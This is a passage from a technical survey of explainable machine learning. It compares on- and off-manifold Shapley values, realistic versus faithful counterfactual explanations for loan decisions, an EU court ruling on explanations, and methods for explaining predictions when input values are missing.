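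Z could be the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data, or any other region that matters to the user. The method therefore makes part of the explanation's validity domain explicit. It needs a second model to determine whether a record is in Z, but not a separate conditional distribution for every coalition.

The method of Taufiq and colleagues still protects against odd behaviour outside Z. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v also differ by at most δ. The scores still add up, but to the difference between the model's output and its average output within Z. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among methods that have this protection and average the model's output over some distribution, theirs stays as close as possible to the off-manifold method.

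The compromise guarantees that unused features score zero only if Z is a box, meaning that the values allowed for one feature don't depend on the others. Even the rule that nobody starts work before 15 breaks this condition, because the number of years allowed in a job depends on age. In the small example, Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Once x2 is known to be 1, the method discards (0,1) and keeps (1,1), so v(x2) is 1 and both features score 1/4. When features depend on each other this strongly, the compromise gives the same answer as the on-manifold method.

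It makes more difference when the correlation is looser. In one experiment, two features had a correlation of 0.85 and the output equalled the first. Taufiq and colleagues explained the output for 500 records and counted how often each method gave the unused second feature more credit than the first. They then changed the function only outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data, and counted again.

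| Method | Original function | Altered outside the region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-manifold | 0% | More than 50% |
| On-manifold | More than 30% | More than 10% |
| Restricted to Z | 4% | About 10% |

The restricted method did best overall, though its error rate also rose, from 4% to about 10%. In theory, the error rate shouldn't have changed if Z lay wholly inside the unaltered region. The estimates of the region were presumably imperfect, as a bank's would be. A larger Z brings the scores closer to off-manifold values and a smaller one gives more protection, so the user still has to trade one aim against the other, but can adjust the balance by changing the size of Z.

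*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations (2022)* suggests a different compromise, which multiplies the model's output by the density of the data before computing the scores, so that rare inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and follow standard normal distributions, and the model's output is exp(x1²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so the only feature the model uses scores zero.

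### The cost of realistic inputs

On-manifold values take a lot of computation because the software must estimate a different conditional average for each coalition. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, five features require 30 estimates and 14 features require 16,382. One approach is to learn the distribution of the missing features and sample from it. Another is to train a new model for each coalition that predicts the original model's output from only the features in that coalition.

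Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tried to speed up the second approach with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN can make predictions for a new table without further training. They compared it with earlier methods on five versions of public datasets. Since nobody knows the true Shapley values for real data, they measured the average squared gap between the model's actual output and the estimated v(S). A smaller gap is better, but even a perfect method would not reach zero, because a few features can't fully determine the output.

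| Dataset | Features | Treating features as independent | Best earlier method | Best version of TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census incomes | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

On the full abalone data, TabPFN cut the time from about 12 hours to four minutes, although it ran on a graphics card and the earlier method did not. On the census data it took three days instead of 35, and a lighter version took about 11 hours with almost the same error. The census runs explained predictions for only 162 people, so even the lighter version would be slow for a bank that has to answer thousands of applicants.

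The paper says that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is "only marginally worse". This is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where TabPFN's error was much closer to the error from ignoring the correlations altogether than to the best method's error. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in sudden steps, and TabPFN works better for smooth models. Olsen and Christensen repeat earlier advice to choose an estimator that resembles the model being explained.

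The choice of estimator can also greatly affect accuracy. In simulations where the features followed bell curves, methods that assumed this were the most accurate, but they became much worse when the data had a different shape. A user with real data doesn't know which assumption is right and usually has little indication of how large the error might be. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out that two of the main packages for on-manifold importance give no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

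### Whether the choice helps people decide

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any of this makes a difference to people who use the explanations. In the study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from data on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's score with either one of eight kinds of Shapley value or no explanation, and decided whether the case was risky.

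No version made people's decisions reliably more accurate, but on-manifold values made them more confident. Their odds of giving a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those of people without an explanation. The figure for ordinary off-manifold values was 1.11, which could easily be chance. On-manifold values also spread the credit over more features than off-manifold values did, and changed more when the input changed slightly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn designers to be wary of on-manifold values, since people who are more confident without being more accurate may rely too much on the model.

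The comparison was not quite even, though, because the on-manifold estimates were less accurate. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained models to estimate each kind of Shapley value. The estimated top feature matched a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for off-manifold values, but only 63% of the time for on-manifold values. So in more than a third of the on-manifold explanations, the top feature was probably wrong even by the on-manifold definition.

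## Must a counterfactual describe a realistic case?

A refused loan applicant can learn from feature scores which details counted most, but not what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual shows her a changed version of her record that the bank's model would accept. The search for one can cover the whole feature space or only records that could describe a real person, and these options can produce very different counterfactuals.

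### The nearest record with a different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the basic method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Let x be the applicant's record, f the model and y′ the output she wants. The program looks for the record x′ that minimises

*λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).*

The first term penalises a record x′ whose output differs from y′, and d is the distance between x′ and the applicant's own record. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Nothing in the formula depends on whether x′ could describe a real person.

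Measuring the distance requires a common scale for the features, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that they rarely share one. For example, no obvious number of euros is equivalent to a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a customer's value and the median) and adding up the results.

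Suppose the bank gives an applicant one point for each year in her job and one for each €100 of monthly income, and subtracts four for each missed payment. The typical gaps are eight years, €600 and one payment. Our 34-year-old applicant, with six years in her job, €2,800 a month and three missed payments, is 16 points short. A change of one unit of distance raises her score by eight points if it is made to years in the job, six if to income and four if to missed payments. The nearest counterfactual therefore gives her 16 more years in her job, for a total of 22, which would mean she started there at the age of 12.

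The 2017 paper contains similar results from a real dataset. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. The program searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the program returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and −1.6 for one who had 3.7.

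These grades came from using plain Euclidean distance, which ignores that exam scores vary much more than grade averages. Adjusting for each feature's spread brought all the proposed averages back to between 2.6 and 3.5. But this only helps with each value separately, so the program can still combine an age of 34 with 22 years in a job.

### Valid, plausible and actionable

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) lists ten properties that researchers want counterfactuals to have. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired decision. It is plausible if it lies on the data manifold, so that such a person could exist. It is actionable if this applicant could become that person, which rules out changing ethnicity or getting younger.

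| Change to the applicant's record | Distance | Valid? | Plausible? | Actionable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 years in the job | 2.00 | Yes | No | No |
| Income of €4,400 | 2.67 | Yes | Yes | Only with a 57% pay rise |
| No missed payments, income of €3,200 | 3.67 | Yes | Yes | No, because she can't undo a missed payment |
| No missed payments, income of €3,000, eight years in the job | 3.58 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in two years |
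| Income of €3,000 | 0.33 | No | Yes | Yes |

(The fourth row works because the bank counts only payments missed in the past two years.)

In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give examples of useless advice, such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary or a loan applicant to be ten years younger. They also warn that advice people can follow may harm them, because models are less reliable where data are sparse. An applicant who makes changes that give her an unusual profile may get the loan and then default on it.

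### How programs keep counterfactuals realistic

Requiring a counterfactual to be realistic usually increases its distance from the original record. If the basic search works, it finds the nearest record that changes the decision, so excluding some records can only leave the result unchanged or move it farther away. In the example, the nearest possible record gives her 19 years in the job, which she would have started at 15, and an income of €3,100. Its distance is about 2.13, compared with 2.00 for the impossible record.

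One approach is to choose a real record from the files. FACE links each past record to others within a chosen distance, leaving out any link that would require an impossible change, such as a fall in age. Each link has a cost:

*cost of a link = its length × (−log p),*

where p is the estimated density of the data halfway along it. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) gives the exact version, which adds up the penalty along the whole line between the two records. FACE then finds the cheapest route from the applicant to a real record that the model accepts with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. A step where p is 0.01 costs as much as one 6.6 times as long where p is 0.5, so FACE may choose a distant record over a near one if the route to it passes through well-populated regions.

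Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial points and images of handwritten digits, so their tests can't show whether a real applicant could follow such a route. The records along the route also belong to different people. If one customer earns €3,000 and another earns €3,400, that doesn't mean the first could come to earn €3,400.

Choosing real records guarantees plausibility, as *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) notes. But the paper also found that plausibility often reduces diversity, because closely related features can't change independently, so the applicant may have fewer options.

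Another approach adds a penalty for low density to the basic formula, which lets the program invent a new record. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) varied the weights in such a formula on data about incomes, reoffending and home loans. Giving distance more weight produced smaller changes but fewer flipped decisions. The weight on density generally affected distance and validity less than the other two weights did. Like the correlated noise described earlier, a density penalty may not exclude a 34-year-old with 22 years in a job, so the bank still needs explicit constraints.

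A program can also search for counterfactuals inside a generative model. REVISE, a method from 2019, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them. The program changes the compressed numbers until the rebuilt record gets a different decision. The rebuilt records tend to look realistic because the autoencoder learned from real ones, but they are generally farther from the original record than the basic method's answers.

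Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, built a benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets that includes all of these approaches. They measure plausibility by fitting a density model to the records that the classifier puts in the desired class. A counterfactual therefore scores well if it resembles people the bank's model accepts, whether or not they would repay.

### When realism hides what the model has learned

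The impossible counterfactual in the points example is useless as advice, but it reveals a fault. The model gives full credit for 22 years in a job to someone aged 34, so an applicant who mistypes the figure or lies about it could get a loan. A program that discards impossible records would return 19 years in the job and an income of €3,100 instead, so the developer would not learn about the fault.

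Insisting on actionable changes can also hide a model's faults. In the law-school example, the program proposed changing black students' race to white. No student can do this, but Wachter and colleagues point out that the proposal is evidence that the prediction depends on race. Holding race fixed to give more useful advice would remove that evidence. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

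Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues show the same conflict in a network that recognises handwritten digits (*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, 2023). They used several methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The basic method's image was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, while REVISE's looked much more like a real 7. The network classified both as a 7 with high probability, so we can't tell from its output which image better represents what it has learned. REVISE's image also depends on the autoencoder, which could produce a convincing 7 even for a network that accepts meaningless patterns as 7s.

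Every valid counterfactual agrees with the model at one point, so Altmeyer and colleagues use a stricter meaning of faithfulness. Where y⁺ is the desired class:

*Plausible: x′ comes from p(x | y⁺), the distribution of real records in that class.*

*Faithful: x′ comes from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the model has learned for that class.*

To sample from the second distribution, they start with random values and repeatedly adjust them to raise the model's score for the class, adding noise each time. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real records in the class. Their method, ECCCo, adds two terms to the basic formula, one that favours a high class score and one that penalises uncertain predictions. The table shows results for California house-price data. Lower numbers are better.

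| Model explained | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary networks | Basic | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks also trained to generate realistic records | Basic | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE halved the implausibility but was hardly more faithful than the basic method. ECCCo was the most faithful and the least plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues think its implausible counterfactuals accurately reflect what those networks had learned. For the other networks, REVISE and ECCCo gave similar results. This suggests that plausibility and faithfulness conflict mainly when the model has learned something unrealistic.

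The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo because ECCCo raises the same class score that generates the comparison samples. Even so, ECCCo scored only about 9% better than the basic method on the ordinary networks.

### Why staying on the manifold is not enough

A realistic counterfactual can mislead even if no generative model has distorted it. Suppose another model refuses our applicant at every income below €4,400 except €3,100, where an accident of training makes it accept her. An income of €3,100 is then a valid and plausible counterfactual, and within her reach. But if her income rises to €3,200, the bank will refuse her again. The counterfactual is true of only one record, but she will naturally assume it also covers slightly higher incomes.

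Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that image classifiers have the same problem. Most methods for images use a generative model to stay on the data manifold, and many look for the smallest change that flips the decision. But a classifier's output has small irregularities even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change may well find one. The result is a realistic-looking adversarial example, from which we learn little about how the classifier usually distinguishes the classes. Bender and colleagues prefer a poor-quality image that correctly shows which features the classifier uses to a polished one that doesn't.

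One method for explaining an image classifier trains a second network that imitates the classifier but has smoother outputs. It uses this network to decide how to change an image, and stops when the original classifier changes its decision. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, keeps the result realistic. The method also looks for several different explanations by forbidding changes it has already used. In one example, a classifier stops labelling a person blond if the method darkens the hair or adds a beard. The bearded face is realistic, but it exposes a flaw in the classifier, because a beard shouldn't affect whether someone is labelled blond.

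*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) extends the argument to molecules and other graphs. It also tests whether each counterfactual changes the decision of a separately trained copy of the model. The non-adversarial rate is the percentage of counterfactuals that change the copy's decision, among those that change the original's. If 80 of 100 attempts change the original's decision and 60 of those also change the copy's, the rate is 75%.

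Both smoothing and the test with a copy filter out peculiarities of the individual model. That suits an applicant, who needs advice that will still work if her income is slightly different. It suits a developer less, because the odd acceptance at €3,100 is a real fault in the bank's model, and the counterfactual that reveals it would be marked as adversarial if the copy didn't have the same fault.

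### Changing the model instead

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, try to remove the conflict by training models whose faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. Their method adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. It generates counterfactuals for some of the training records, using the model as it stands.
2. It pairs each finished counterfactual with a real record from the desired class, then adjusts the model to raise the real record's score and lower the counterfactual's. These adjustments gradually cancel out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real records.
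3. It takes slightly changed records from the early stages of each search and trains the model to keep giving them their original label, which makes it more robust to adversarial examples.

Step 2 ignores differences in features that people can't change, such as age. This should make the model rely more on features that people can change. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that it does for linear classifiers, under certain assumptions about the data.

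They tested the method on four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, comparing each network with one trained in the ordinary way. They generated the counterfactuals with a version of ECCCo. The table gives the results for the real data. "Cost" is the distance to a valid counterfactual when some features, such as age, must stay fixed, and the last column gives the share of searches that found a valid counterfactual under the same restriction.

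| Dataset | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Successful searches, ordinary → new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census incomes | −0.2% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) | 99% → 70% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 97% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |

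The paper's headline figure, a fall in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The figure is based on a second measure, which compares all the counterfactuals as a group with all the real records. On the four real tables, implausibility fell by 25% to 63% on that measure.

These averages include only successful searches. For credit-card default, the new model's cost figure leaves out about a quarter of the cases. Those may well be the hardest ones, and the people in them would get no counterfactual. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals.

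The new models were much more accurate than the ordinary ones on adversarially altered records. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that meaningless associations had inflated the ordinary network's accuracy on that dataset, since that accuracy dropped quickly when they altered the records adversarially. But those associations helped the network predict records it had not seen, so they were fragile rather than meaningless. The method should also reduce the model's sensitivity to age. A measure of that sensitivity fell from 0.20 to zero on credit-card default, but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit.

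Training with REVISE's counterfactuals often brought smaller gains and was more likely to reduce plausibility. This fits the earlier evidence that these counterfactuals partly reflect the autoencoder, which makes them less useful for correcting the model.

A bank that adopts counterfactual training gets a new model, which it can't use to explain a refusal it has already issued using the old one. The bank also chooses which features to protect. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that it could misuse this choice to make decisions depend on things that disadvantaged groups find harder to change, such as education.

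### What the Court of Justice said

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025, C-203/22), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court considered what kind of explanation would be enough.

Paragraph 62 comes close to describing a counterfactual. It says that the national court "could, inter alia, find" it clear enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have altered the outcome. Such information can therefore count as an adequate explanation, but it is not compulsory. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is similarly cautious, saying that this information "could in particular be appropriate".

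The judgment does not require the varied data to be realistic. It also does not require the variation to be the smallest one that works, or one that the person could bring about. It mentions official guidelines that call for "real, tangible examples", but these concern the significance and consequences of automated processing, which the national court had not asked about.

Other parts of the judgment are more demanding. The explanation has to match what the firm actually did, so the stated effect of a variation must be true of the real system. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which a complex formula alone is not. The right is mainly meant to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. Learning that a different sex or date of birth would have changed the result might help an applicant do that more than advice to earn €4,400 a month.

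## What can be explained when attributes are missing?

The explanations so far all start from a complete record, but real forms have blanks. A value may be missing because it is unknown, withheld or not applicable, and these cases need different treatment.

An applicant who works on commission may not know her monthly income. She still has an income, so a program can consider every value it might take, or estimate it from the rest of her record.

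If she knows her income but won't state it, the blank is a clue. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" if the gaps are unrelated to any of the values, and "missing at random" if they depend only on recorded values, as when older people are less willing to reveal their income and their age is on record. If richer people are less willing, the gap depends on the hidden number, and the data are "missing not at random". A bank that filled these gaps with the average of the incomes it knew would guess too low. *Marformer* (2026), which presents a neural network for estimating missing values, notes that estimating them in this last case also requires knowing how likely people are to leave the value out. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values*, add that people should be able to keep some details private, which a good estimate would partly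 defeat.

An applicant without a job has no true value for "years in current job", and any number the bank fills in would describe someone else. "Not applicable" should therefore be one of the attribute's values. Her record is then complete, and the usual explanation methods work.

### Every decision a gap leaves open

Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, avoid guessing. They give an incomplete record z the set of all classes that it could receive once somebody filled the gaps:

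*κ′(z) = the set of classes κ(v), for every complete record v that agrees with z wherever z has a value.*

Call this set T. A sufficient reason is then a minimal set E of the known values such that

*κ(y) is in T for every record y that has all the values in E.*

Their main example is a decision tree for dengue fever, adapted from one in *Decision Tree Algorithms Predict the Diagnosis and Outcome of Dengue Fever* (2008). Tanner, Schreiber and colleagues built the original tree from data on 1,200 patients in Singapore and Vietnam. The adapted tree has four classes: probable dengue, likely dengue, likely non-dengue and probable non-dengue. One patient has a haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 35%. Her lymphocyte count is 0.25, her platelet count is 100 and her white-cell count is 5.0, all in thousands per cubic millimetre. Her temperature and neutrophil count are missing.

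A program can't try every possible temperature, but it can check, for each of the four classes, whether any completion of the input would be assigned that class. Here, some completions would be classed as likely dengue and others as probable dengue, but none as either of the other two classes. To explain this result, the program starts with the four known values and tries to drop each in turn.

| Value dropped | Could the tree now answer "non-dengue"? | Values still in the reason |
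| --- | --- | --- |
| Haematocrit | No | Lymphocytes, platelets, white cells |
| Lymphocytes | No | Platelets, white cells |
| Platelets | Yes, so the program puts it back | Platelets, white cells |
| White cells | Yes, so the program puts it back | Platelets, white cells |

The program has to keep the platelet count because a patient with more than 193,000 platelets and more than 4,900 neutrophils could get a non-dengue result. If it tries the values in the opposite order, it ends with platelets and haematocrit instead. The sets from these two orders are the only sufficient reasons.

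Suppose a nurse then records a temperature of 36.3 °C. The set shrinks to likely dengue alone. Béjar and colleagues prove that a reason for an incomplete record remains a reason after somebody fills the gaps, but only for the original set. Platelets and haematocrit still guarantee one of the two dengue classes. To guarantee "likely dengue" alone, the reason also needs the temperature. (All of this concerns what the tree will answer, and the tree can be wrong. In Tanner and colleagues' cross-validation, the original missed about 29% of the dengue cases.)

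Missing values don't increase the worst-case complexity of computing these explanations. The program runs the same kind of check at each step as it would for a complete record, and starts with fewer values to drop. If finding one reason takes polynomial time for a type of model, as it does for decision trees, it still does when values are missing, and finding T adds only one check per class.

The method also works whether a value is unknown or withheld, because it covers every completion, however unlikely. But this can make the answer very vague. With only two classes, T contains either one class or both, and if it contains both there is nothing to explain. For example, suppose our applicant leaves her income blank under the points system from the previous section. She would get the loan with an income of €4,400 or more and be refused with anything less, so T is "approve or refuse" and she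 learns nothing from it.

The idea of considering every way to fill in missing values comes from database research, where each way is called a possible world. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020) applies this idea to missing values in the training data, where each possible world is a different training set.

Statistical methods can give narrower sets by accepting some errors. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) studies sets that contain the true outcome, such as whether the applicant repays, with a chosen probability, say 90%. The sets are built to contain that outcome rather than the model's answer. The basic guarantee holds only on average over all patterns of missing values. If one applicant in ten leaves the income blank, the sets could be wrong for all of them and still be right 90% of the time.

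### When a constraint closes the gap

Constraints can rule out some completions. Suppose a model uses only sex, returning 1 for women and 0 for men. In one record, the patient is pregnant but sex is missing. Over the whole feature space, the patient could be a woman or a man, so the model could return either class. Under Cooper and Amgoud's rule "pregnant implies female", the patient must be a woman, so the model must return 1, and "pregnant" is a sufficient reason for that answer.

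"Pregnant" is an odd reason, since the model doesn't use pregnancy. If the record gave the patient's sex, Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test would discard "pregnant" in favour of "female". But a reason can use only known values, so "pregnant" is the best available here.

The bank's rule that nobody starts work before 15 can settle a loan decision in the same way. Suppose our 34-year-old applicant gives her income of €2,800 and her three missed payments, but leaves out her years in the job. She has 16 points without them, so she would need 22 years in the job to reach the required 38. At 34, she can have at most 19, so the model will refuse her however long she has worked there. The reason consists of her age, income and missed payments. Her age has to be included, even though it isn't used in the points system, because it limits her years in the job.

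Béjar and colleagues show that constraints can be added to their definition, again without raising the complexity. But a false constraint does more damage when attributes are missing than in a complete record, because it can fill in a value that nobody has checked. For example, if a male patient has a pregnancy code by mistake and his sex is blank, the rule that patients with pregnancy codes are female fills in the wrong sex.

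### Leaving values out on purpose

The researchers created the missing values in the paper's experiments themselves. In one set of experiments, they took a single path through a decision tree for each of five public datasets, kept the four to seven features that the tree tests on that path, and left the others blank. They then asked why the tree did not predict certain unwanted classes, for example why it did not classify an animal as a mammal. One or two features were always enough to explain this.

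We can learn little about missing data from these results, because the features on a path already determine the tree's answer and the missing ones could not have changed it. The experiments instead tested the effect of asking a broader question, since explaining why an animal is not a mammal can take fewer features than explaining why it is a fish.

Their other, more useful experiment examines a published decision tree for diagnosing whether a patient with suspected meningitis has the meningococcal form. One path leads to a positive diagnosis for a male patient over five who lives in an urban area and is vomiting, with no other symptoms. The researchers left vomiting blank and found that being male, over five, from an urban area and without a headache still guaranteed the diagnosis. On another path, age and area of residence were enough, so for some patients the diagnosis doesn't depend on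 any symptom. This is hard to see by reading the tree because the path includes tests for symptoms, even though the diagnosis is the same whatever those tests show.

### What happens when a program guesses

Most software fills in a missing value with an estimate, which is called imputation. The estimate may be the average of the attribute's known values, its average among similar records, or a prediction from the record's other values. MICE, a widely used program of the last kind, predicts each incomplete attribute from the others and repeats this until the estimates settle.

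*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A model accepts a record (x, y) if x + y is at least 4. The true record is (1, 1), but x is missing and the program imputes it as 2.

| | Before the change | Advised change | After the change | x + y | Accepted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
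| Imputed record | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | Yes |
| True record | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | No |

The model accepts the counterfactual (2, 2), so it is valid, but the advice "raise y by 1" is wrong because it is calculated from the imputed input instead of the true one. The imputation did not change the original decision, so checking that decision would not have revealed the problem.

Kanamori and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose income, $30,000, is missing from the data. The program fills in the average, $66,000, and advises her to pay off one existing loan. That would be enough for someone earning $66,000, but not for her. If the lender keeps using the imputed figure, she will get the loan after following the advice and may be unable to repay it.

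For a linear model with one missing feature, imputed as its average, they prove that

*average squared error in the advice ≤ (w²σ² + γp) ÷ (the sum of all the squared weights).*

Here w is the missing feature's weight in the model, σ² is the feature's variance, p is the chance that imputation changes the decision, and γ is the average squared score in the cases where it does. So a missing value matters most when the feature varies a lot and has a large weight, as income usually does.

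The ARMIN method generates many plausible completions of the record and looks for the lowest-cost change that works for a chosen share of them. In the tests, it used 100 completions and the change had to work for 75% of them. In one example from the Give Me Some Credit data, an applicant's income was missing, and ARMIN found the lowest-cost change that worked on the true record, which was to have three fewer payments 90 days late, at a cost of 3.00. Filling in the average income gave advice with a cost of 2.75, but that advice failed on the true record. A method that required the change to work for all the completions gave valid advice at a cost of 5.42.

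The number of completions needed rises steeply with the number of missing values. If a program draws evenly from the range of a single missing value, the paper's bound implies that about 30 draws give a 95% chance that at least one differs from the true value by no more than 5% of the range. With two missing values it takes about 300 draws, and with three about 3,000.

### Ten methods on records with gaps

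Leofante and colleagues tested ten counterfactual methods, including ARMIN, on four datasets about wine, diabetes, concrete and a power station. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, then removed one, two or three values at random from each of 100 test records. They imputed the missing values in three ways (ARMIN used only MICE) and checked whether each method's suggested changes worked on the true record.

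Nine of the ten methods always returned a counterfactual that the model accepted. The tenth, Wachter and colleagues' basic search, did so about 85% of the time. But the advice worked much less often on the true records. Five of the methods are "robust", meaning they look for counterfactuals that remain valid if, for example, the bank retrains its model. With one value missing, the median share of advice that worked was 0.856 for the robust methods and 0.713 for the others. With three missing, the medians fell to 0.703 and 0.589.

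Robust methods probably help because their advice tends to move a person well past the decision boundary, which leaves room for imputation errors. In the small example, advice to raise y by 2 instead of 1 would have worked on the true record. But the person then has to make a larger change, and the robust methods did have a higher cost than the method that only minimised cost.

The choice of imputation often mattered as much as the choice of method. The table gives the share of advice that worked when two values were missing.

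| Method | Concrete: similar records | MICE | Average | Power station: similar records | MICE | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APAS (robust) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| RNCE (robust) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| BinaryLinearSearch | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| ARMIN | – | 0.79 | – | – | 0.75 | – |

The power-station records have only four features, so removing two hides half of each record. BinaryLinearSearch isn't designed to be robust, yet it did best there when the imputation used similar records.

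ARMIN's advice worked about as often as advice from the robust methods, but ARMIN produced the least plausible counterfactuals of all the methods. On a scale where −1 is an ordinary record and lower numbers are more isolated, its counterfactuals scored −1.40 on the concrete data and −2.87 on the power station data, while RNCE's scored about −1.1 on both. Leofante and colleagues suspect that requiring a change to work for many completions pushes the result away from real data.

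The test was easier than real use in two ways. The gaps were completely random, whereas people often have reasons for withholding a value. The researchers also chose each target using the model's decision on the true record. A bank with an incomplete form doesn't know that decision, so if imputation turns a refusal into an approval, the bank's program will advise no change.

### Imputation and Shapley values

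Imputation also changes feature attributions. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a linear model that has one feature. The feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, so filling a gap with the average makes the Shapley value zero. If a bank did this for an applicant who left her income blank, she would read that income made no difference. That is true of the figure the bank used, but her real income could have made a large difference.

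They then randomly removed 20% to 80% of the values from several datasets. For the California house-price data, they compared the resulting Shapley values with those of a linear regression trained on the complete data. Lower numbers are better.

| Treatment of gaps | Prediction error, 20% missing | Shapley error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | Shapley error, 80% missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
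| missForest (random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| DIMV (assumes bell curves) | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| Average value | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| XGBoost, no imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |

The treatment of missing values that predicts best does not always best preserve the Shapley values. With 20% of the data missing, missForest had the lowest prediction error but DIMV had the lowest Shapley error. The missing data also changed the ranking of the features, from latitude first on the complete data to median income first under every treatment.

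Vo and colleagues also conclude that using XGBoost, which builds boosted trees and accepts missing values directly, seriously distorts explanations. Their evidence is weak. XGBoost is a different model from the linear regression, so its Shapley values would differ even if nothing were missing. On the California data, its Shapley error was about the same with 20% missing as with 80%, which suggests that most of the error did not come from missing values. On a diabetes dataset, however, the error rose from 0.063 to 0.224, so missing values may have contributed more there.

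*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) studies data from several sites, some of which lack whole groups of features. Imputing the missing features before computing the Shapley values added a systematic bias that more data would not remove. Squared errors were up to 3.1 times those of methods that did not impute.

Imputed values are also uncertain, so an explanation computed as if they were known will look more precise than it is. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) found that earlier studies had measured how imputation shifts explanations, but not how much uncertainty it adds to them.

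### Is there a decision to explain?

All this assumes that the model has made a decision about the incomplete record. Leofante and colleagues object that in some settings it hasn't. If a loan model is defined only for complete applications, it has made no decision about an incomplete one, so advice on how to change that decision is meaningless. By contrast, a power station that is producing too little power does so whether or not a humidity sensor works, so its operator can still ask what would raise the output.

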